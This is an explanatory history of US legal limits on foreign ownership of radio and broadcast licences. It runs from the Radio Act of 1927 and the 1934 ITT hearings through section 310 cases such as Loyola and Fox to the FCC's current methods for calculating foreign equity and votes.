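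The new law ended every existing licence, as Davis points out, so established stations had to apply again and pass the ownership test. The law made no exception for foreign owners who had invested under the 1912 Act. A committee of the American Bar Association had argued in December 1926 that closing existing stations without compensation would be unconstitutional. It meant stations that the government might close to reduce interference, but a foreign-owned station could have made the same argument. Congress provided no compensation in such cases, and Davis thought the constitutional question would depend on how the regulator acted.

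An applicant had to give facts about its citizenship and the station's ownership under oath, in whatever detail the regulator required. The regulator was at first the new five-member Federal Radio Commission. After a year most licensing was to pass to the Secretary of Commerce, but the commission would keep the power to revoke licences. If the application showed that aliens could vote more than one-fifth of the stock, the regulator had to refuse the licence, even if the station would serve the public well. Foreign control had not been a ground for refusal under the 1912 Act, as the Sayville case had shown.

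Section 12 also prohibited the transfer of a licence, "either voluntarily or involuntarily", to anyone who could not have obtained it directly. A British creditor, for example, could not take over an American station's licence when the station's owner went bankrupt. Even a transfer to an American needed the regulator's written consent, which gave officials a chance to ask who was backing the buyer.

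The ban on transfers did not cover a sale of shares, because the licence stayed with the same company. For example, it would not apply if aliens could vote 10% of a company's stock when it received its licence and investors in London then bought another 15% on the stock exchange. But the regulator could demand a new sworn statement at any time, and under section 14 the commission could revoke a licence if the statement revealed facts that would have justified refusing it in the first place.

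Revocation was slower than refusal and gave the company more protection. The commission had to give thirty days' notice, and if the company asked for a hearing, the order had no effect until the hearing was over. The company could then appeal to a federal court. Section 14 made a licence "revocable", so the commission did not have to revoke it and could give the company time to reduce its foreign vote. If officials did nothing, the foreign vote became an issue again when the licence expired, after at most three years for a broadcasting station and five for any other.

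The licence condition put more pressure on a company than a charter clause did. Breaching its charter exposed RCA only to a shareholder's lawsuit, whereas a licensee that exceeded the statutory limit could lose the right to operate, which would hurt its American shareholders as much as the foreign ones. A false oath carried a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Only Congress, not the shareholders, could change section 12.

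The Act made RCA's charter clause more useful to the company. An ordinary business could not stop its shareholders from selling to foreigners, so stock exchange trading could put it over the limit without any decision by its managers. RCA faced less risk if, as the evidence suggests, foreigners could vote only shares with special certificates. Foreign investors could then buy as many ordinary shares as they liked without adding to the number that aliens could vote. Shares held by American nominees remained a risk, because the Act counted them if the nominees were representatives of aliens.

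### Telegraphy or propaganda

Zajácz concludes from archival research that the ownership rules in section 12 were aimed at wireless telegraphy as a weapon of war. She calls the Act "hybrid legislation" because it regulated both telegraphy and broadcasting, and the ownership rules belonged to telegraphy, the older use of radio. Many later accounts instead connect section 12 with broadcasting and the fear that a foreign owner would use a station for propaganda. EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes the Act as "preventing foreign ownership in broadcasting".

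The dates support her, since officials drafted a limit on alien stock in 1916 and regular broadcasting in the United States began only after the war. Daniels was concerned instead with neutrality in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, a letter he drafted on 30 March 1917, a week before the United States entered the war. He warned of the harm that high-power stations could do "in the hands of private interests under foreign influence". Their signals crossed the country's borders and brought it into direct relations with many nations, and he thought only strict military control could keep it neutral. A station on Long Island that passed military information to one side could have drawn the United States into a dispute with the other. The letter is marked "Do not send", so it is evidence of what Daniels thought but not of what he told Wilson.

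Concern about foreign ownership outlasted the war. In 1922 the Navy's Stanford Hooper wrote in Radio Broadcast that foreign ownership of American Marconi's high-power stations had threatened embarrassment to "our status as a sovereign state". Two years after the Act, Stewart (1929), in *Radio*, still treated the nationality of those who controlled international radio as extremely important because of a merger of British radio and cable companies, which the book presents as an attempt to dominate international communications.

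Several other parts of the Act dealt with message traffic and would have made little sense in a law about broadcasting alone. Section 17 barred a radio company and an international cable or telegraph company from merging if the merger would substantially reduce competition. Section 10 let the regulator impose the conditions used for submarine-cable licences on any station that exchanged commercial messages with a foreign country. Section 30 let naval stations carry commercial messages where private companies could not meet the demand.

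The main evidence that Congress meant section 12 to guard against foreign propaganda is that it covered every kind of station. By 1927 there were 671 broadcasting stations and only 22 transoceanic ones. If Congress had cared only about overseas telegraphy, it could have limited the alien clauses to stations that exchanged messages with other countries, as it did with the cable conditions in section 10. But the citizenship rule in the 1912 Act had already applied to every kind of station, and the drafters may simply have kept that coverage.

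The CIA's *History of Legislation Prohibiting Aliens from Radio Broadcasting in the United States*, a short paper released in 2004, offers more direct support. It reports that the Army and Navy opposed commercial broadcasting under alien control. However, it uses "broadcasting" loosely, since it also covers the alien rule of 1912, when there were no broadcasters. It mentions fear of competition as a reason for the rules in the 1920s, which would fit either reading.

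The Act's treatment of paid programmes is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of propaganda. Section 19 required a station to announce who had paid for a programme, but did not stop it from selling time to foreigners. A foreign government could therefore buy an evening on a station owned entirely by Americans, if the station was willing to sell and announced who had paid. Davis reports that stations charged between $25 and $600 an hour.

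Evidence of alarm about foreign propaganda is easier to find in the following decade. FBIS, the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, dates the rapid growth of short-wave propaganda to the years before the Second World War. The transmitters were abroad and needed no American licence, so section 12 could not have kept those programmes out. According to Time's *Radio QRX*, Representative Emanuel Celler, who feared Nazism, responded in the late 1930s by proposing that the Navy build a $700,000 station to broadcast the government's own programmes to South America and the whole United States.

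## Section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934: reaching the parent company

The 1927 Act did not count stock that foreigners held in a licensee through another American company. It also applied its citizenship rule only to the licensee's board, so a parent company could have any number of alien directors. In the early 1930s the Navy pressed Congress to close these gaps. The Navy's main example was International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), a New York holding company with telephone, cable and radio businesses in many countries.

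### ITT and Mackay Radio

In 1934 ITT controlled four American companies that carried messages. John W. Mackay had helped to found one of them, the Commercial Cable Company, and to lay its Atlantic cables. Herring and Gross (1936) explain in *Telecommunications* that he then assembled the second, the Postal Telegraph system, because the cable messages had to be collected and delivered on land and the dominant telegraph company, Western Union, was a competitor. The other two were All America Cables, which served Latin America, and Mackay Radio and Telegraph, which sent telegrams by radio between US cities, to ships and across the Atlantic and Pacific.

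Mackay Radio qualified for the station licences it needed because ITT, an American corporation, held all its stock. ITT's own 6.6 million shares were listed on the stock exchange and circulated abroad, with no restriction on who could buy or vote them. ITT's president, Colonel Sosthenes Behn, described the shares at a Senate hearing in March 1934 and put the portion owned in foreign countries at 9.35%, or about 617,000 shares (Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce, *Federal Communications Commission*, 1934).

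That figure was based on shareholders' addresses, not their nationalities. It included shareholders in Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands and Americans living abroad. It left out any British subject who lived in Manhattan and any Londoner whose New York broker was the owner of record. Behn also told the senators that ITT was "practically 99 percent" American-owned, which does not match his own figure.

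If the 9.35% figure was roughly right, ITT would have met the one-fifth limit even if Congress had applied it to parent companies in 1927. The holding company therefore helped ITT little with the share cap, but more with the rule on directors and officers. Captain Stanford Hooper, by then the Navy's director of communications, quoted a 1931 statement by Behn that several of ITT's senior officials and most of its junior ones were not Americans.

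Hooper accused ITT of circumventing the 1927 Act, and the committee's chairman, Senator Clarence Dill, called the holding company "a device set up to dodge the law". Behn denied the charge, and Hooper's own testimony weakens it, because he said ITT had been a wire and cable business until competition from RCA forced it into radio.

### Behn's objections

S. 2910, the bill before the committee, would have set the same limits for a licensee and any company that controlled it. Neither could have an alien officer, more than one-fifth alien directors, or stock of which more than one-fifth "may be owned or voted by aliens". If a parent exceeded a limit, its subsidiary could not hold a licence.

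Behn accepted foreign-ownership limits on licensees. ITT owned all of Mackay Radio's stock, so it could easily reprint the certificates with whatever restriction Congress wanted. He said ITT could not do the same with its own shares, because it would have to call in all 6.6 million and issue new ones. American Telephone and Telegraph, which also held radio licences, had no restriction on its shares either. RCA had avoided this problem by putting the limit in its charter before it issued any stock.

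Behn also argued that a company could not know who its owners were. Certificates often changed hands for long periods before a buyer registered, and the register gave a name and address but no nationality. He gave the hypothetical example of a John Smith of 100 Central Park West, who was presumably American but could easily be a citizen of another country. Even an accurate count could be out of date within a week.

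Behn thought the phrase "may be owned" made this worse because it set a test "based on possibility" instead of fact. Anyone could buy ITT's shares, so on a literal reading aliens "may" own all of them. Behn imagined a group buying up stock, and someone then claiming that aliens owned more than 20%. The company would lose every licence because of trades it could not stop, which he called confiscation.

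Dill thought Congress could simply add the words "as of record", so that the company would answer only for the ownership recorded in its books. Senator Wallace White of Maine replied that this would not solve the problem, because the owner of record could be in one place and the beneficial owner in another. Dill agreed that certificates could change hands secretly, but he saw no alternative short of "a secret service system to follow down every ownership of stock". Senator Augustine Lonergan suggested that trustees vote the foreign-held shares, but Behn said this would need the consent of all existing stockholders.

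Behn wanted Congress to leave parent companies out of the bill and let the new regulator study the question. He warned that a strict rule would invite other countries to retaliate against ITT's businesses there. When Dill pressed him for an acceptable figure, Behn first declined, then said that 20% to 25% was "quite all right" if the lawyers could find a workable form. He said he preferred 25% because the merged British cable and radio company had the same limit.

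Dill was impatient with the request for more time. The committee had discussed the question for three or four years, and both houses had passed a similar provision the year before in a bill that the President never signed. Dill said that Behn or a representative had been satisfied with that version, which did not include the word "owned". This supports Behn's claim that he objected more to the form of the rule than to the percentage, since a company is more likely to know who votes its shares than who owns them.

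### The Navy's case

Hooper testified the next day and supported the bill, but wanted it stricter. The 1927 Act had barred a licensee with even one alien director. S. 2910 would have let aliens fill up to a fifth of the seats, and Hooper asked the committee to restore the complete ban. He also asked for national defence to be included among the purposes of the Act, and for permission to keep secret information out of the new commission's public records.

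The Army and Navy Joint Board, which coordinated the two services, had gone further in January 1934. It recommended that every director of a US communications company or its holding company be a citizen, that aliens own no more than one-fifth of the stock, and that foreign-owned stock carry no voting rights. Hooper read these recommendations to the committee but said the Navy would wait until the following year to press for the rest.

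Hooper's reasons concerned what the Navy had to tell radio companies before a war began. Its own stations could not handle all wartime traffic, so it planned to use commercial stations and wanted to train their staff in peacetime. The training would disclose secret call signs, codes, frequency plans and methods of deceiving an enemy by radio. Hooper said that any director could demand whatever information the company's president had, so a single foreigner on the board was enough to prevent this cooperation.

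Behn had told the committee that the existing law was adequate, partly because the government could take over ITT's American property in an emergency. The Navy had already answered that argument in a letter of March 1932, which Hooper put into the record. In it, the Secretary of the Navy wrote that authority to seize stations in wartime was "not sufficient", because officials and company executives had to share plans beforehand. Seizure would give the Navy the transmitters once a war had started, but it would not protect secrets that a director had already learned.

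The weak point in the Navy's case was that Hooper named no secret that ITT had leaked. When Senator Henry Hatfield asked whether the concern arose because information had reached Europeans, Hooper answered that it came from the Navy's wartime experience and its plans for the future. Senator Hamilton Kean thought the Navy was watching the wrong stations, because a traitor would use a small secret transmitter, not one that belonged to a big company whose stations were publicly known.

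The Secretary's letter is also evidence of why Congress limited alien ownership in 1927. In it, he names espionage and propaganda, both carried out through foreign-owned stations in the United States before and during the First World War, as dangers that led to the Radio Act. This is the Navy's account, written five years after the Act. The propaganda would have travelled mostly as telegraph messages.

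Both witnesses cited British practice, but their accounts conflicted. Behn said that Guglielmo Marconi, a foreigner, was a director of the British holding company, that foreigners could own 25% of it, and that the government had little influence. Hooper agreed about the 25%, but said that the board was entirely British and included government representatives, and that the operating company had no foreign stock.

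### Loyalty and foreign business

Hooper worried more that ITT's foreign business would change the company, whoever owned it. Each foreign subsidiary brought its own officials and influence, he said, and as the business abroad grew, the American part would matter less. A manager in another country could not increase sales by opposing that country's government, so he would do what it wanted. The directors in New York might never hear of it, and they would sympathize with a manager who "turns in a good balance sheet".

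In *The Hegemon-Centric Corporation*, Zajácz finds a developed theory behind such remarks. In the early 1930s the US government had to rule on applications for a radio licence in the Republic of Panama from ITT and United Fruit, an American company with its own radio service in Central America. The Navy and the State Department disagreed. Navy officials reasoned that a company that expanded abroad came under the influence of the states where it did business. They most feared that an American company would become loyal to the most powerful state in the world, and they thought ITT was heading that way.

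The theory explains why the Navy treated two American companies differently. Hooper quoted a 1934 bulletin in which RCA declared itself "free from foreign influence, control, or domination" because its charter reserved its offices and 80% of its voting stock for Americans. Against ITT, he quoted the 1928 annual report, in which the company welcomed the more than 1,300 new British shareholders it expected after buying a telephone company, United River Plate. The Navy had helped to create RCA and had reason to favour it. RCA also had foreign interests, including minority holdings in South American stations.

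The evidence for the theory is thin. The number of British shareholders shows that ITT was becoming more international, but not that Britain directed it. The argument about local managers is more convincing, because a telephone company depends on the government that regulates it. But it applies mainly to the company's local business, and Hooper did not explain how pressure on a manager in Buenos Aires would reach Mackay Radio's stations in the United States. The 1932 letter suggests one route, since international companies exchanged technical information and moved foreign staff among their subsidiaries.

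If the theory was correct, a foreign-ownership cap was the wrong remedy. Less than a tenth of ITT's stock was held abroad, well within every proposed limit, and an ITT owned entirely by Americans would have depended just as much on foreign governments. One passage of Hooper's statement contains a remedy that fits the theory better, which would let American companies run communications in other countries only if they owned no radio stations in the United States. That would have forced ITT to choose between Mackay Radio and its foreign businesses, and might have forced a similar choice on RCA. Hooper did not include this remedy in his proposed amendments.

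### What Congress enacted

The committee replaced S. 2910 with a new bill, S. 3285. The report on the new bill is dated 19 April, about five weeks after the hearing, according to the catalogue entry for Dill (1934), *Communications act of 1934, report to accompany S. 3285*. The President approved the Act on 19 June 1934. The table compares the first bill and the witnesses' requests with section 310(a) as printed in U.S. Congress' *The Communications Act of 1934* (1934).

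| Subject | S. 2910 | What the witnesses sought | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien directors of a licensee | Up to one-fifth | Navy: none | None |
| Alien stock in a licensee | Up to one-fifth that aliens "may" own or vote | Joint Board: up to one-fifth, without votes | Up to one-fifth "owned of record or voted" |
| Alien directors of a parent | Up to one-fifth | Joint Board: none | Up to one-fourth |
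| Alien stock in a parent | Up to one-fifth that aliens "may" own or vote | ITT: up to 25%; Joint Board: up to one-fifth, without votes | Up to one-fourth "owned of record or voted" |
| If the parent exceeds a limit | No licence | ITT: let the new commission study the question | No licence if the commission finds that refusal or revocation serves the public interest |

Hooper got all three of his amendments in substance. Congress restored the ban on alien directors of licensees, named national defence among the Act's purposes, and let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) withhold secret information affecting national defence. But he did not get a requirement that all of a parent company's directors be citizens. A parent could have three aliens on a board of twelve, and each could ask the company's president for the information Hooper wanted to protect.

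Congress did not grant Behn's main request, which was to wait for the commission's study, but the final text answered most of his practical complaints. It set the parent's limit at the 25% he had called fair and replaced "may be owned" with a test that a company could apply to its own books. It also gave parents almost a year after the President's approval to comply, because the limit applied to stock that aliens owned or voted "after June 1, 1935". The date appears only in the words about stock, so a parent with an alien officer or too many alien directors had no grace period.

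No statement by a senator ties these changes to Behn, but three of them closely match his testimony, and Dill had asked him for a written proposal. ITT probably needed to do little about its shares, because its foreign holdings were 9.35%, well below one-fourth. Its officers were a greater risk, because one alien officer was enough to bring a parent under the rule. Behn's statement about foreign "senior officials" does not show whether any of them was an officer of ITT itself.

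### How the limits worked

Section 310 kept the 1927 Act's fraction for licensees but changed which stock counted toward it. The 1927 Act counted stock that aliens "may" vote, so non-voting shares did not matter. Section 310 counted stock that aliens either owned of record or voted. If aliens were the registered owners of the 60 non-voting shares in the earlier example of a company with 40 voting and 60 non-voting shares, the company could hold a licence under the 1927 Act but not under section 310.

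The change also affected RCA, because ordinary shares that foreigners held without votes now counted toward the federal limit if the foreigners registered them in their own names. RCA's charter could still stop foreigners from casting too many votes, but it could no longer guarantee that the company would stay within the limit.

In another respect, the new wording was looser. If an alien had the right to vote shares that someone else owned of record, those shares now counted toward the cap only if the alien voted them.

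The Act only partly met White's objection about beneficial owners. As in 1927, shares held by an American nominee counted toward the foreign-ownership cap if the nominee was an alien's representative. But the company's books would not show whether a shareholder represented an alien or what the shareholder's own citizenship was.

The parent limit applied only to a licensee "directly or indirectly controlled by" another corporation. Because indirect control counted, the limit also reached a parent's own parent. S. 2910 had treated ownership of 15% of a company's stock as initial evidence of control, which the owner could try to rebut. The Act has no such presumption and does not define control. If a largely foreign-owned American company held 30% of a licensee but another shareholder ran the licensee, the parent limit did not apply.

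The last words of the clause made the limit on parent companies much weaker than the limit on licensees. A company whose parent exceeded the limit was barred from holding a licence only "if the Commission finds" that refusing or revoking the licence would serve the public interest. Without that finding, the company remained eligible, even if the FCC had not decided that the foreign ownership was beneficial.

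If a London company directly buys more than one-fifth of an American radio licensee's stock, the licensee is ineligible and the FCC cannot make an exception. If the London company instead forms a Delaware company that buys all the stock, the licensee can hold a licence unless the FCC finds that refusing or revoking it would serve the public interest. The FCC could try to prevent this by treating the Delaware company as the London company's representative. But if every foreign-owned American parent were a representative, the one-fifth limit would apply to them all and the separate rule for parents would have almost no purpose.

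The rule for directors and officers allowed a similar arrangement. According to a file on a later bill at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, an American company with alien officers or directors could get a licence indirectly by forming a subsidiary run entirely by citizens. The FCC asked Congress in 1972 and again in 1974 to make the law fairer to small corporations. ITT could easily keep a separate company for its radio licences, but a family business that used radio in its trucks might not find it worthwhile.

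Congress made one exception to all the limits in section 310(a). The government could still license radio sets on American ships, aircraft or other mobile stations if a statute or treaty required them. A shipping company with a Norwegian director could therefore still get a license for the distress equipment its ships were legally required to carry.

Section 310(b) extended the 1927 rule on licence transfers to takeovers of the company that held the licence. A transfer of control now needed the FCC's written consent, which required the FCC to decide that the transfer was in the public interest. An investor could still buy a stake too small to give control without the FCC's consent, so foreign holdings could grow through ordinary trading until they reached a limit.

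### A Jesuit university and the word "representative"

Congress again barred "the representative of any alien" from holding a licence, again without defining the term. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered its meaning in *Noe v. Federal Communications Commission* (1958). Three applicants had competed for a television channel in New Orleans. The FCC's hearing examiner recommended a newspaper company, but the FCC chose Loyola University, which is run by the Society of Jesus, a Roman Catholic order. A losing applicant, James A. Noe & Company, argued that Loyola was ineligible because it represented an alien, the order's head in Rome.

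Loyola was a Louisiana corporation with no stock to count. All its directors were US citizens, but they also had to be Jesuit priests attached to the university. The university's president was the rector, or head, of its Jesuit community. The order's Superior General, a Belgian who lived in Rome, appointed the rector on the recommendation of the order's regional head, an American. The rector could appoint between one and three directors. The regional head chose three more from the rector's list and controlled the assignments of the other priests.

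An alien thus chose the university's president, who helped choose the board. Most people would say that a Belgian businessman with the same power over an ordinary company had a good deal of control over it. The court still ruled for Loyola, because it found that the order's superiors had never used their authority to interfere with how the university ran its radio station, and that Loyola was legally and financially independent of the order. The court held that an alien's appointment of the rector was "not enough" to make Loyola ineligible.

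The judges also relied on the purpose of the law. They quoted a remark from the 1927 Senate debate that the limits rested on the idea of "preventing alien activities against the Government during the time of war". They saw no such danger from the Jesuits. They also quoted the statement in Dill's 1934 committee report that section 310(a) was meant to "guard against alien control and not the mere possibility of alien control".

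That distinction is close to Behn's complaint that the first bill tested possibility instead of fact. The committee may have written the sentence to explain why it had dropped the words "may be owned or voted", in which case the sentence was about how to count shares. The court applied it to the broader question of whether an unused power to appoint people amounts to control.

The distinction does not work for section 310(a) as a whole. Unconnected aliens with small holdings can together make a licensee ineligible, though none of them controls it. A single alien on a board of fifteen also makes the licensee ineligible, even though the other directors can outvote that person on everything. These fixed limits guard against the possibility of control, or against access to information, and the FCC does not have to show that anyone has used either. The distinction suits the parts of the section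 that call for judgement, which are the meaning of "representative" and the public-interest finding for parent companies.

Past conduct has a weakness as a test of who is a "representative". The Superior General could have appointed a new rector and given him instructions the day after the judgment, whatever the earlier record showed. The Navy had wanted to rule out this kind of risk, because a radio company could behave perfectly in peacetime and still be dangerous in the first week of a war. To rule it out here, the court would have had to deny a licence to an American university with an American board because of something that had never happened.

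The decision gives limited help to a business with foreign connections. The judges stressed that Loyola's directors were religious leaders and that the chain of authority was mainly ecclesiastical. They added that people with comparable power to appoint in a business might have to count as principals in the application, but they did not decide the question.

### The four sets of rules

The table summarizes each set of foreign-ownership rules, with the two 1934 limits on separate lines. The 1919 entry is based on the interpretation of RCA's charter that best fits the evidence.

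| Rule | Who is covered | What is counted | Threshold | Directors and officers | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Act of 1912 | Every applicant for a licence | No shares; only an individual's citizenship or a company's place of incorporation | None | No rule | None; the Secretary had to license an eligible applicant |
| RCA charter, 1919 | RCA alone | Shares that foreigners could vote | 20% of shares outstanding | All US citizens when elected | The board decided whether to issue foreign share certificates; shareholders could amend the charter |
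| Radio Act of 1927 | Every licensee | Stock that aliens "may" vote | One-fifth | No aliens | None when granting a licence; revocation was optional |
| Communications Act of 1934, licensee | Every licensee | Stock that aliens own of record or vote | One-fifth | No aliens | None when granting a licence; revocation was optional |
| Communications Act of 1934, parent | Any corporation that directly or indirectly controls a licensee | Stock that aliens own of record or vote after 1 June 1935 | One-fourth | No alien officers; up to one-fourth of directors may be aliens | The limit applies only if the FCC finds that refusal or revocation serves the public interest |

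## How foreign ownership is counted

Foreigners can own a fifth of a company's shares and hold half its votes while supplying nearly all its money. To apply a 25% limit, the regulator must therefore decide which of those figures to compare with it. In section 310, Congress limited foreign ownership of "capital stock" without defining the term, and much of the FCC's present method of measuring it dates from 1995 or later.

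### The present text

The limits are now in section 310(b) of Title 47 of the U.S. Code. Under paragraph (3), a company cannot hold a licence if more than one-fifth of its capital stock is "owned of record or voted" by aliens, their representatives, foreign governments and companies organised under foreign law, counted together. If another corporation directly or indirectly controls the licensee, paragraph (4) limits the same holders to one-fourth of the parent's capital stock. As in 1934, the parent's limit applies only if the FCC finds that refusing or revoking the licence would serve the public interest.

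These paragraphs cover fewer licences than the 1934 limits, which applied to almost every station. Congress narrowed the limits in steps, listed in the amendment notes to the U.S. Code. It exempted alien pilots' aircraft radios in 1958, visiting foreign amateurs in 1964 and certain permanent residents in 1971. In 1974 it rewrote the section, and the limits now cover only broadcasters, common carriers and two kinds of aeronautical station. A common carrier sells communication to the public, such as a mobile telephone company. A business that uses radio only in its own trucks can now have any number of foreign shareholders. Foreign governments still cannot hold any station licence.

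### Alien officers and directors after 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed the limits on alien officers and directors but kept the limits on stock. Congress struck the words that made a licensee ineligible if "any officer or director is an alien", and the similar words about a parent's officers and one-fourth of its board. Schmidt (1997), in *International Telecommunications Transactions*, notes that the final negotiations between the two houses removed language that would have lifted the restrictions on foreign ownership.

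The amendment only deletes words and includes no explanation, but the investments of the time suggest a reason. Schmidt describes American telephone companies seeking capital from Europe's newly privatised ones. In June 1995 Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom agreed to buy 20% of Sprint, an American long-distance carrier, and they eventually paid $3.66 billion. Investors that large usually want seats on the board. A large company could already easily keep aliens off the board of its licensed subsidiary, but the limits on a parent's officers and directors were harder to avoid.

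The repeal reversed the Navy's 1934 priorities. Captain Hooper had cared more about directors than shares, because a single alien director could ask for military secrets. Since 1996, a licensee with only American shareholders has been able to fill its whole board with aliens and still report no foreign ownership, although the FCC can ask whether the company has become an alien's representative.

At stations that have no shareholders, directors count towards the foreign-ownership caps. The FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies for Broadcast, Common Carrier and Aeronautical Radio*, an order adopted on 29 January 2026, treats each seat on the board of a noncommercial educational station as an equal share of the votes. One alien on a board of five has 20% of the votes, which is exactly the limit for a licensee. One alien on a board of four has 25%, which exceeds that limit, and the FCC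 cannot make an exception for a broadcaster. If the four-member board belongs to a parent organisation instead, the limit is 25%, so the alien's share is exactly at it.

A station's by-laws can change the result by giving some directors more votes than others, if state law allows it. The four-member board could qualify by giving its alien member only a tenth of the votes. The FCC can ask for the by-laws and has warned that it will act against sham agreements.

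### Votes and capital in the Fox case

The FCC had to decide whether to measure foreign ownership by votes or by capital in a dispute over the television stations that Rupert Murdoch's company, Twentieth Holdings, had bought after he became a US citizen. The company had agreed in 1985 to pay more than $2 billion for them. Its preferred stock carried most of the votes. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC Reviewing How Murdoch Bought Stations* reports that Murdoch at first shared this stock with Barry Diller, Fox's chairman, and took over Diller's part when Diller left. That gave Murdoch 76% of the votes. News Corp, the Australian company that Murdoch headed, had the other 24% and had supplied more than 99% of the capital.

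The New York branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) challenged this structure in 1993. According to *The Little Network That Could*, its lawyer argued that minority buyers already struggled to bid for stations against American capital and would struggle more against foreign capital. NBC, a competing network, filed its own petition in November 1994.

The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001), which concerns a later purchase by Fox, summarises the two decisions that followed. In May 1995 the FCC ruled that News Corp was over the 25% limit. It would have been just under if the FCC had counted only votes, but the FCC also counted the capital News Corp had contributed and its right to virtually all the profits. The FCC then separately found that Murdoch controlled the company, both through his majority of the votes and in the daily running of the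 business.

News Corp's executives had argued that Murdoch also controlled News Corp, through his family's 32.7% of its shares. That could not change the count, because the statute includes stock owned by a company organised under foreign law, regardless of who controls the company.

Both sides had a reasonable case on whether to count non-voting capital. Taylor, in *Witch-Hunt or Whitewash?*, argues that the statute's wording suggests Congress wanted to count it, so that foreigners could not gain influence by supplying most of a company's money while keeping their votes under 25%. Fox relied on the 1934 Senate report, which distinguished alien control from the mere possibility of it. The court had used that distinction in the Loyola case. Taylor's reading fits the text better, because Congress wrote "owned of record or voted", which makes ownership enough without a vote.

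The text is less clear about how to measure ownership. "Capital stock" could mean the number of shares or the money paid for them. If a company sells an American 76 shares at $1 each and a foreigner 24 shares at $1 million each, the foreigner holds 24% of the shares but has supplied nearly all the capital. By looking at the money paid, the FCC prevented companies from meeting the limit by issuing many cheap shares to Americans.

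Fox had little warning that the FCC would count a parent's capital contributions. Commissioner James Quello, the only member left from the FCC of 1985, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* (1995) that the FCC had not clearly ruled on this by 1985, and he called its later precedents "a moving target". In 1985 he had asked who would control Fox and was told that Murdoch would have 76% of the voting stock. He did not think it mattered who supplied the equity. The FCC found that Fox had not misled it.

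In July 1995 the FCC allowed Fox to keep its ownership structure. It gave weight to Fox's good faith, to the fact that Murdoch, an American citizen, controlled the company, and to the tax on a restructuring, which it estimated at $200 million to $720 million. It also saw no reason to think that Australian investment raised national-security concerns. Fox could buy more stations on the same terms. Quello agreed with the result, but wrote in *Separate Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello* (1995) that the FCC gave Fox too little credit for creating a fourth national network.

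The weak point in the decision is that Murdoch, who cast 76% of the votes as an American, was also chief executive of the Australian company that had nearly all the money at stake. Quello said nobody had ever found any foreign influence over Fox. It is hard to see what such influence would have looked like, since News Corp did not need to pressure Fox when Murdoch ran both.

The FCC examined control again in 2001, when Fox bought ten more stations. A new subsidiary was to hold the stations' equipment and receive 95% of their net income, while the company Murdoch controlled held the licences. The FCC asked which company would decide on programmes, staff and finances. The licensee could overrule the subsidiary on all three, so Murdoch was still in control. His own investment of $760,000 earned a fixed 12%, or $91,200 a year, however much the stations earned.

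### Stakes held through a chain of companies

The FCC now calculates foreign equity and foreign votes separately. *Citizenship and filing requirements under section 310(b) of the Communications Act*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a licensee to get approval before foreigners hold more than 25% of its parent's equity or more than 25% of its parent's votes. A company can exceed the limit on one measure but not the other.

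The licensee calculates an investor's equity by multiplying the percentages at each link in the ownership chain. It does the same for votes held through corporations, except that a link counts as 100% if it carries 50% or more of the votes or gives actual control with less.

Suppose a foreign fund owns 40% of company A, A owns 60% of company B, and B owns the licensee. A and B are American corporations whose shares each carry one vote, the fund does not control A, and all the other shareholders are American. The fund's equity in B is 40% of 60%, or 24%. But because A controls B, the licensee counts A's stake as 100% when calculating votes, so the fund's votes in B are 40% of 100%, or 40%. The licensee needs approval because of the votes, although the equity is within the limit.

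If A owns only 45% of B and does not control it, both figures fall to 18% and the licensee does not need approval. The table adds three variations.

| A's stake in B | Fund's equity in B | Fund's votes in B, as counted | Over 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 40% | Yes, on votes |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | Yes, on votes |
| 45%, without control | 18% | 18% | No |
| 45%, with actual control | 18% | 40% | Yes, on votes |
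| 60%, and the fund controls A with its 40% | 24% | 100% | Yes, on votes |

The rule makes sense because a company with most of B's votes can choose B's whole board. B's other shareholders cannot stop it, so their holdings do not weaken the influence of anyone with a say in A. But the count can exaggerate that influence. If one American owns the other 60% of A, the fund will lose any ordinary vote at A that the American opposes, yet its votes in B still count as 40%. Also, when A's stake in B rises from 49.9% to 50%, the fund's counted votes double from about 20% to 40%, while its equity barely changes.

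The result also depends on which company counts as the parent. Some licensees had measured foreign ownership at the first company in the chain with a direct foreign shareholder, which in this example is A, where the fund's equity would be 40%. The FCC's January 2026 order did not change the multiplication, but it confirmed that the parent is the first American company above the licensee that controls it and does not itself hold a licence covered by the limits. In this example that is B, where the fund's equity is 24%.

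The nationality of an intermediate company can matter more than that of its ultimate owners. If A were a Canadian corporation, its whole 60% of B would count as foreign, even if Americans owned the rest of A. News Corp's whole stake in Fox counted as foreign in the same way.

The FCC assesses the limits for licensees and parents separately, so foreigners can use both. Suppose foreigners own 20% of a licensee directly, and an American parent that owns the other 80% is itself 25% foreign-owned. Neither limit is exceeded, but foreigners hold 40% of the licensee's equity, half directly and half through the parent.

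Partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) need a different rule, because an investor's influence depends on the partnership or company agreement. Suppose a licensee's parent is an LLC and a foreign pension fund has contributed 2% of the LLC's capital. The FCC treats the fund as having 2% of the votes if the agreement bars it from taking part in management, it does stay out, and it has only the usual investor protections. Otherwise, the FCC treats the fund as having 100% of the votes. Broadcasters have their own version of these conditions.

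The FCC explained in 2026 that it uses that figure only to identify which investors need its specific approval. It does not treat such a fund as actually controlling the parent. The figure would seem absurd as a measure of power, because two such funds would have 200% between them.

### Shareholders that a listed company cannot see

All these calculations depend on a company knowing who its investors are, and Sosthenes Behn of ITT had denied at the 1934 Senate hearing that companies know this. The foreign total also changes as shares are traded. When the two European companies bought their 20% of Sprint, other foreigners already held some of its stock. According to Schmidt, Sprint sought approval for up to 28% to allow for likely changes in the total.

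In 2016 the FCC adopted a method for companies listed on US stock exchanges. A company must use what it knows, or reasonably should know, in the ordinary course of business. Its sources include:

- its share register and what it knows of the holdings of its officers, directors and employees;
- reports that large shareholders and investment managers file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets;
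- its own annual and quarterly reports;
- anything it has actually learned from lawsuits, financing deals, shareholder votes or elsewhere.

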